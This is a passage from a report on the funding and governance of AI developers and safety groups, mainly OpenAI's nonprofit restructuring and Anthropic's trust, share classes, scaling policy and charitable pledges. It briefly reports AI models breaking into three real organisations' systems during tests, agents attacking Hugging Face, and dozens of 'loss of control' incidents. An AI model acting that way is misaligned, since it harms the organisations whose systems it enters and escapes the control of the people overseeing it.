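| Their employees | Refuses donations from staff of frontier AI companies | Refuses donations from staff of major AI companies |
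| Free use of AI models | Accepts it | No stated rule |
| Governments | Accepts grants and a contract | Refuses |
| Political parties | No stated rule | Refuses those active in AI policy |

Astralis is stricter about government money, which makes sense for a foundation that supports AI governance in several countries. METR has a support contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law. That income would be a conflict of interest if METR judged the office's work, but it matters less when METR tests a company's model. Astralis also funds METR, so its rule covers its own funding and not what its grantees accept.

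METR's acceptance of free model use is the larger gap. METR had $71 million in new commitments, so it could have paid the $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation itself, which would have removed one reason to doubt its independence. But no payment would have entitled it to the agents' records. Neither organisation's stated rule covers donors who merely own shares in AI companies.

Epoch AI, by contrast, does paid work for AI companies. Its *Support us* page lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Readers can judge such conflicts of interest for themselves only if they learn of them in time. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but Epoch did not reveal this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done remarkably well on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.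 Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner, and admitted that it should have insisted on being able to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

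## Whether a charitable mission survives investors: OpenAI

A single contract let OpenAI control what Epoch could disclose. Investors can have more influence than that over an organisation that needs more of their money, and OpenAI has itself been under this pressure since 2019. It began as a charity, and its history is the best-documented test of whether a charitable mission survives investors.

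### Pledges of $1 billion

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, who included Musk, Altman, Thiel and Hoffman, had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received about $130.5 million in donations, or 13% of that. The backers didn't necessarily break their word, since OpenAI said at launch that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years.

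Musk gave $38 million through an intermediary, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by making OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla. Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, refused, and Musk left the board that year.

At this stage the board had complete control of the nonprofit, which employed the researchers, owned their work and decided what to publish. No investor could object. Its weakness was its income. It had $51 million of expenses in 2018, according to tax filings reported in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. At that rate, all the donations it ever received would have lasted about two and a half years, and the cost of training models was rising fast.

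### Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, almost a quarter of all the donations OpenAI received. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected the benefit to come mainly from a partnership with OpenAI and less from the money. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

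The grant was therefore an attempt to influence a developer from inside. Open Philanthropy disclosed personal conflicts of interest in making it. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created its company in 2019, so he had a say in the limits it placed on investors. He left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, became a director later that year, but Open Philanthropy owned no part of OpenAI and had no further formal claim. Outsiders can't tell how much difference the seat made, because the board's discussions are private. An investor who had put in $30 million at that point would still have had shares in 2023, when the people who cared most about the mission needed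 support.

### The company of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors and give employees a financial stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose founding agreement put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

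Formally, the nonprofit had given up part of the future profits but kept all of its control. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times the total donors ever gave.

The nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million in 2019 because most of the research, and the spending on it, had moved to the company. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP that tax forms are a poor guide to how far OpenAI served its charitable purpose. He thinks the important questions include whether its product serves humanity as the founders intended, which tax forms don't show.

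The move did change the board's position, however. The researchers, who had worked for the charity before 2019, now worked for a company in which they had a financial stake, and the charity's directors could give orders only as long as the staff were willing to stay.

The caps also began to loosen. OpenAI had said that later investors would have lower ones, but in 2023 the press reported that the company had agreed to let caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. A cap that grows at that rate doubles about every four years, so it hardly limits an investor who waits long enough.

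### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board used its main power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion, had no vote and learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

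More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair.

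The crisis did not change the nonprofit's legal powers, and its board could still dismiss the chief executive. But everyone now knew that the staff and Microsoft could make a dismissal impossible to carry out, and any later board would have to take that into account.

It is less clear that this was a contest between the mission and profit. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman misled the board several times, including about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors could not oversee safety properly, and the dispute concerned the mission even if it was not about a particular product.

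The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave staff almost no explanation and had not lined up a chief executive whom employees would accept. A better-prepared board might have won, but an organisation whose value lies mainly in its staff will always be hard to govern against their wishes. Giving staff shares makes this harder when the board wants to slow the company down.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

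In 2024 OpenAI began planning to end its nonprofit's control of the company. Investors who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but could cut its contribution sharply if the restructuring was not finished by the end of the year.

In December 2024, OpenAI published its plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares, and would use that wealth for charitable work in areas such as health, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than it had imagined in 2019, and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

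The argument about money was sound. OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That is more than 80 times what donors gave the nonprofit in its whole history. But OpenAI later raised such sums without ending the nonprofit's control.

Critics first objected to the price. In February 2025 Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board turned them down and said OpenAI was not for sale. Although the bid came from a competitor, the offer made it harder for OpenAI to hand over control for much less.

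The deeper objection was that no price could compensate the charity for giving up control of OpenAI. A group of former employees, legal scholars and Nobel laureates made this case to the attorneys general in April 2025, in an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. The law tied OpenAI's assets to its charitable purpose, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most work, benefits everyone. The letter argued that controlling a leading AGI developer serves that purpose directly in a way that no amount of money for hospitals and schools can. It also pointed out that the public would lose the cap on investors' returns and a board whose first legal duty was to the mission.

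California was already investigating the conversion, and the rating service Charity Navigator warned donors about the investigation on its *Openai Inc* page. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It still planned to abolish the caps on investors' returns.

### The agreement of October 2025

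OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding. Their main terms were:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
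- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see its safety information.
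- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second term goes well beyond the balancing that Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. A director of OpenAI Group who delays a dangerous release doesn't have to show that the delay is good for shareholders.

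The Foundation also received its 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would get more if the company reached a valuation milestone. Under the published terms, the milestone is a more than tenfold rise in the share price after 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest.

In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair because OpenAI never published all the caps or the order in which investors would be paid. The Foundation gained a surer source of money but gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which was the outcome the caps were designed for.

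The weakest part of the agreement is who sits on the boards. When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, was also a director of the company. The Foundation can dismiss the company's board, but most of its own directors would be removing themselves. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities worry about the Foundation's independence and accountability for similar reasons. According to a note on the OpenAI Foundation's website, Christiano was appointed on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. He fills that place if he has no seat on the company's board. The two separate directors could then ask difficult questions, but the others could still outvote them.

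The attorneys general are the main outside check on OpenAI, and in November 2026 one of them, Bonta, sued the company over safety. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case depends on the 2025 agreement, it will be the first test of whether a court will enforce the agreement's safety terms. Either way, Bonta's charge is hard to reconcile with directors considering only the mission when safety is at stake.

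### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he helped fund into a way to enrich themselves and investors. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Microsoft was also a defendant.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury deliberated for less than two hours before finding on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision, accepted it immediately and dismissed all his claims.

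The reasoning depends on when Musk knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing. The law gave him three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. He filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024, so the cut-off dates for those claims were August 2021 and August 2022. A third claim had a cut-off of November 2021. Musk told the court that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so involved in its early years should have known much sooner. The jury agreed with OpenAI, which had publicly announced both its company and Microsoft's investment in 2019.

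The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers denied any binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit and argued that OpenAI needed a commercial structure to pay for its research. Musk's own 2018 proposal makes it harder to believe that he objected to any for-profit company on principle, and by the time he sued he owned a competitor, xAI.

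Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. OpenAI's structure stands unless that court reverses the judgment.

The ruling makes it hard for donors to challenge a charity that changes gradually. OpenAI moved away from a pure nonprofit in stages over several years. A donor who sued in 2019, when investors' returns were capped and a charity was in charge, would have struggled to show any harm, but one who waited until the harm was plain would have been too late. Donors who want to enforce a mission would do better to write conditions into the grant, with a right to get the money back, than to rely on a lawsuit years later.

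### What the charity has given away

For several years after 2019, the nonprofit was a very small grantmaker. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions. OpenAI's tax return for that year lists $7,672,066 in programme expenses, of which $7,610,333 was grants, leaving about $62,000 for any charitable work of its own. Two of the grants, about a quarter of the grant money, were for AI safety: $1 million for the industry's AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for superalignment research at Berkeley (Observer, 2026).

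The Foundation's wealth is now far greater. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the rights tied to the valuation milestone.

The value has probably risen a lot since then. Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, reports that a funding round in November 2026 valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at that price, but the Foundation's stake has probably shrunk as the company issued new shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation included the new money and the Foundation bought none of the shares, its stake fell to about 22%, which would be worth around $275 billion at the November valuation.

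The sums that the Foundation has announced, approved and paid are much smaller, and press reports often mix them up.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6M | Grants to other organisations | Granted |
| October 2025 | $25B | Health and AI resilience | Announced, with no timetable |
| 2025 | About $41M | Grants to more than 200 organisations | Granted |
| March 2026 | At least $1B | All programmes, over the next year | Announced as a goal |
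| June 2026 | More than $130M | AI resilience | Being finalised; no list of recipients |
| September 2026 | More than $125M | Public datasets for health research | Announced, with some recipients named |
| October 2026 | $50M | 163 community nonprofits | Awarded, with all recipients named |
| About April to early December 2026 | $1B | All programmes | Approved |
| The same months | Several hundred million dollars | All programmes | Paid |

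Nearly all the grants in 2025 went to community groups. Observer reports $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. If the $41 million total includes these grants, only about half a million dollars was left that year for everything else, including AI safety.

The $25 billion is the largest number but the least informative, because the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money when The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) covered the first grants. Spending it at $1 billion a year would take 25 years. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. But OpenAI's nonprofit filed its 2024 tax return as a public charity, and public charities have no such minimum.

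The Foundation has done better on its nearer goal. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item from 4 December, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. That fits the lower totals that the press reported in late September. The Foundation therefore appears to have approved a year's worth of grants in eight months, though most of the money may still be unpaid.

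How much of it is for AI safety remains unknown. In June 2026 Zaremba promised in *Resilience in the age of AI* to share the AI resilience grants "publicly soon", but no list of recipients had appeared by early December. The delay is odd because the Foundation has published details of its other grants. It named all 163 recipients of its community grants when it announced them in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026), and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described several of the health projects. Some biosecurity and cybersecurity work may need discretion, but that would hardly explain withholding every name.

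Even a full list might contain little work on controlling advanced models. AI model safety is only one of the resilience programme's four areas. An equal split of $130 million would give it about $33 million, roughly a fifth of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. Zaremba explains this breadth by saying that OpenAI's early team thought benefiting society depended mainly on solving technical alignment, which he now considers only part of the problem. He may be right, but a board whose mission is as broad as benefiting humanity can redirect money to work far removed from safety research without amending its charter.

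### Failure or success

People who think the structure failed can point out that its limits did not hold once they became a burden. Investors disliked the caps on their returns, so OpenAI removed them. Three of the directors who dismissed the chief executive lost their seats within days. When the nonprofit's control made it harder to raise money, management tried to end that too.

This reading has to explain why the attempt stopped halfway. Two attorneys general saved the nonprofit's control, and they had the power to intervene only because OpenAI had been founded as a charity. The usual explanation gives the structure no credit, but if the founders had started an ordinary company with the same mission statement, its board and shareholders could have dropped the mission without asking any state official. The charitable form did protect something, though only with outside enforcement.

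People who think the structure succeeded have the stronger case on money. Donors gave the charity about $130 million, and it now owns shares worth more than a thousand times as much. The charity also appoints every director of one of the world's leading AI developers. No ordinary grant to AI safety has produced anything comparable.

They have more trouble defending the events of 2023, the overlapping boards and the unpublished grants. They can fairly reply that the Foundation received its shares only in October 2025, and that shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. That explains the slow spending but not why there is no published list of recipients. OpenAI chose to have the boards overlap and could change that at any time.

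On balance, the charity's wealth has survived investors much better than its independence has. If the safety committee stopped a release that management wanted, that would be good evidence that the independence is real. The Foundation's wealth makes such a decision harder. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 22% stake would lose about $28 billion, more than the Foundation has promised to give away.

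OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 with the Foundation still in control, an arrangement that Inside Philanthropy calls unusual. Interfax-Ukraine expects the listing in 2027. A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to fund grants, and to sell enough of them to depend less on OpenAI's growth. It would also bring in many more shareholders who bought at a high price and would be affected immediately by any delay.

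## Whether a mission-bound company stays bound: Anthropic

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, less than six months after Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Its founders had all worked at OpenAI, but they chose to protect the mission without putting a charity in control. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, has the right to choose most of the directors.

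The prospectus shows that Anthropic's founders have kept a good deal of control, although in July 2023 Vox thought it remarkable that they were ceding control of their board to outside experts.

### How the trust works

The trust holds one special share, called Class T, which pays nothing and carries no vote on most matters. It lets the trustees elect and remove a designated group of directors. In late 2023 that group was one director out of five, as an Anthropic spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and was due to grow to three. Under the prospectus, the group makes up a majority of the board.

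Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. According to the company's 2023 description, Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Investors therefore can't fill the trust with their own people, but nobody outside the trust could vote the trustees out if they grew too close to management.

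The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus. If they thought he was taking reckless risks, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected that he should be dismissed. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who agreed.

Stockholders could stop the trustees before they acted. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and described this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority. Without that figure, outsiders couldn't tell whether Amazon, Google and a few other investors could abolish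 the trust whenever they liked.

### What the listing changed

The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
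| F | The seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain matters | No |

Founder LLC holds the single Class F share. Its members have one vote each and decide by majority, so any four can direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The Amodei siblings need only two of the others. General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

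The founders' voting rights do not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. They can give away most of their shares without losing control. That removes one common reason for founders to put off giving, but they could also keep control long after they had stopped bearing much of the financial losses from the company's mistakes.

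The founders can also overrule the trust if enough employees join them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this among the main findings of a close reading of the prospectus. The employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. In 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff have a formal way to do something similar without outside investors' agreement.

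Supporters can say that this puts the final decision with the people who know the company best and chose to work there because of its mission. But the trust was supposed to restrain those same people, and it offers little protection if the founders and most of the staff make a mistake together.

The new structure does address an older worry about investor pressure. In 2024, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* asked whether Anthropic could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion it had raised in the previous year. Both now hold Class N shares, which give them no general vote. Public investors can vote but can't determine the outcome. According to the prospectus, the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of public investors.

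Anthropic's suppliers have another kind of influence. The company has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. The report puts all its cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, and at that rate the contracts would take up at least two-thirds of it. If Anthropic stopped selling its best models for long, it would struggle to pay for the contracts, regardless of who held the votes.

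Still, Anthropic can withstand a delay better than most young companies. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two or three years of those payments even before the listing.

The trust was meant to make Anthropic's board more independent. But because the trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules on independence. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominations and corporate governance committee, which would normally exclude executives.

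The trust should eventually gain much more control of Anthropic. Once most of the founders have left, their Class F share will disappear, and so will the employees' Class E votes. The board will also split into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Even if someone outside the trust obtained the Class T share, the rules would still require directors to follow the public benefit purpose. This will be little comfort to anyone who expects the most dangerous systems within a few years, because the founders will probably still be in charge then.

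### Whether the trustees would act

There is no public record of the trust removing a director or opposing the company's management. The trustees may have had no reason to intervene, they may settle disagreements in private, or they may be too weak or too deferential to try. Outsiders can't tell which, because the trust publishes so little about its work.

The trustees' backgrounds also raise doubts. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was a trustee in 2023. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A drug company's chief executive knows a lot about deciding when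 a product is safe enough to sell. But neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee must rely on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to explain the technical evidence.

The requirement that trustees be "financially disinterested" also doesn't rule out every conflict of interest. It concerns share ownership, but a trustee who owns no shares may still work in a field to which Anthropic's founders and employees are likely to give billions. Nothing suggests that this has affected any decision.

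Anthropic says it limited the trust on purpose. During the crisis at OpenAI, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he said it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said that the founders wanted stability and "don't want their company to fall apart". But she thought a similar crisis was possible at Anthropic.

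Guarding against a reckless board and against reckless management are both reasonable goals, but they conflict. Anthropic has accepted more risk from management to reduce the risk from its board. Its trustees can act only through directors, and the founders and staff can overrule them. The trustees are therefore unlikely to wreck the company within days, but they are also unlikely to stop a release that management has decided on.

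### Decisions that cost money

The company's decisions are easier to judge than the trust. Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue for its principles. The trust did not yet exist when Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, according to its *Core views on AI safety*, chose to use it for safety research before any public release. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the field.

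A more expensive case came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the American Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its government contracts and its business with defence contractors. On 27 August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The refusal may have won Anthropic some customers and recruits, but its managers couldn't have known that they would win in court. Their refusal is good evidence that they will accept a serious commercial risk for a principle.

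The refusal is weaker evidence about whether the trust works, because Amodei and his colleagues wanted to refuse. A structure of this kind is tested when management would rather give in.

### The pledge to pause and the pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. From 2023 the policy contained a promise to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

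Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be more dangerous. This is close to the founders' original argument for building a company at the frontier, so the change doesn't prove that investors forced it. But the old promise mattered because it applied even when stopping was expensive. Anthropic can now carry on in a close race, when a pause would cost it most, without breaking its policy. The same argument would justify continuing at almost any level of danger, as long as a competitor was close behind.

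The best evidence that Anthropic has stayed bound to its mission came that summer. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. It did this while preparing for its listing, when a company has strong reason to avoid delays.

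The pause shows that Anthropic can still stop some training without a rule forcing it to. It was partial and short, though, and it followed break-ins that could have brought lawsuits, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. OpenAI, which has a very different structure, paused some of its own training after the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents probably explain both pauses better than either company's legal form. The commercial cost to Anthropic also seems to have been modest. Its revenue still grew 45% that quarter, and thezvi blames the slower growth mainly on the relative quality of its models.

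The February revision is stronger evidence than the summer pause, because it changed Anthropic's general policy, while the pause dealt with one emergency. The prospectus points the same way. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does. However, Anthropic does warn investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its purpose, even at a cost to shareholders.

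There is no public evidence that the trust influenced the February revision or the summer pause. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust before making changes, so the trustees presumably knew about the revision in advance, but what they advised is not public.

### The shares promised to charity

Anthropic's listing also meant that several promises to give away shares were worth very large sums. Each estimate of their value depends on the share price, which moved sharply. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that they fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closed that day at $81.91.

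The table multiplies the number of shares in each pot by the $83 offer price, which is safer than relying on reported valuations of the company. On 24 November, Mint put the valuation at around $1 trillion, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* put it at $1.5 trillion, presumably because they counted different numbers of shares.

| Pot | Shares | Value at $83 | Who chooses the recipients | When they can receive money |
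|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Nearly 850 million | $70B | Anthropic | After stockholders approve the fund; no required payout |
| Founders' pledges | 1.36 billion | $113B | Each founder | No announced deadline |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20B | Each employee | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company matching | Over 550 million | $46B | Employees, since the company matches their gifts | As employees give |

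The four pots were worth about $249 billion at the offer price, about $335 billion at the opening price and about $227 billion at the low point on 24 November. On paper, the amount charities might receive fell by over $100 billion in four trading days.

Together the pots hold about 3 billion shares. If 850 million shares are 5% of the company, 3 billion are nearly 18%, which is close to the "roughly 20%" Anthropic says it has dedicated to the public good. Pledges employees made after September could explain some of the difference.

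### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic can add another 2% of its shares to the fund for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline, according to Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. With the offer price as the baseline, the first threshold is:

$83 × 1.5 = $124.50

The shares have never traded that high. If they did, the original 5% would be worth about $106 billion and the extra 2% about $42 billion. But the board decides whether to add the extra 2%, so the rule gives charities no claim to it.

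Anthropic chooses who receives the fund's money. It could also take all the money back, Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026). But the fund's Class N shares carry no general vote, so management can't use them to strengthen its control. When the fund sells shares, buyers will get ordinary Class A shares.

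Press reports differ on whether the fund has received its shares. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch article, says it has. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, stockholders have to approve the transfer first. If that vote counts as a general matter, the founders can approve the transfer themselves.

UA.News also describes $200 million for research on AI's impact on workers as the fund's first commitment. But in AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic says it had already committed that money and might now need "bolder approaches". The $200 million is therefore probably not new giving from the fund. A $50 million gift to San Francisco in November did not come from the fund either, according to Anthropic.

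### What the founders and employees have pledged

The founders' pledges are the largest pot and the least binding. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their equity. AP's estimate of $112 billion, carried by KSL, agrees with the share counts in the prospectus. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, or about 1.70 billion in total:

0.8 × 1.70 billion × $83 ≈ $113 billion

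The pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Each founder would keep shares worth about $4 billion after giving away the rest. The day after the debut, Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than 3.37 million shares to the underwriters for over $280 million. That was about 1.4% of what each owned, well within the fifth they may keep, so we can't infer from the sales whether they will honour the pledge.

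Anthropic matches employees' share donations, giving three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer employees. About half of the staff take part. TechCrunch estimates that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, or roughly 240 million shares at around $95 each. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, about 2.3 for each share pledged. If the estimate is right, longer-serving employees pledged nearly two-thirds of the shares.

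TechCrunch's widely quoted total of $156 billion is the sum of these two amounts and the value of the Public Benefit Fund, and it leaves out the founders. At the offer price, the same shares are worth about $136 billion.

The matching shares follow the employees' choices, so Anthropic can't redirect them to causes it prefers. At $83, employees could direct about $66 billion, nearly as much as the company's own fund. Some of that money will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants later, so a gift in 2027 may not reach a working charity for years. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

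These pledges give Anthropic's founders and staff the same charitable reason to want growth that the OpenAI Foundation's directors have. If the trustees replaced the board to hold back a profitable model and the share price fell, the employees who had pledged the most would see their chosen charities lose the most. Those employees would also have the most Class E votes to help the founders overrule the trust.

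## Whether customers will pay for safety research

A company that only tests or monitors other companies' models needs far less investment than one that trains frontier models. If its customers pay enough, its researchers don't need grants or jobs at an AI developer. *AI safety needs startups*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that it would be good for safety to become an ordinary purchase, since large organisations already know how to weigh a cost against a risk.

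Some customers are paying. Alice (2026), a security company that tests AI models, says its annual recurring revenue is approaching $100 million and that it works with eight of the ten leading developers. But Alice spent nearly a decade tracking fraud and extremism on large online platforms, and the revenue figure includes that older business.

### What safety companies sell

| Product | What it does | Typical buyer | Why the buyer pays |
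|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Looks for ways to make a model misbehave, usually before release | AI developers | To find faults before attackers do, and to have an outside check |
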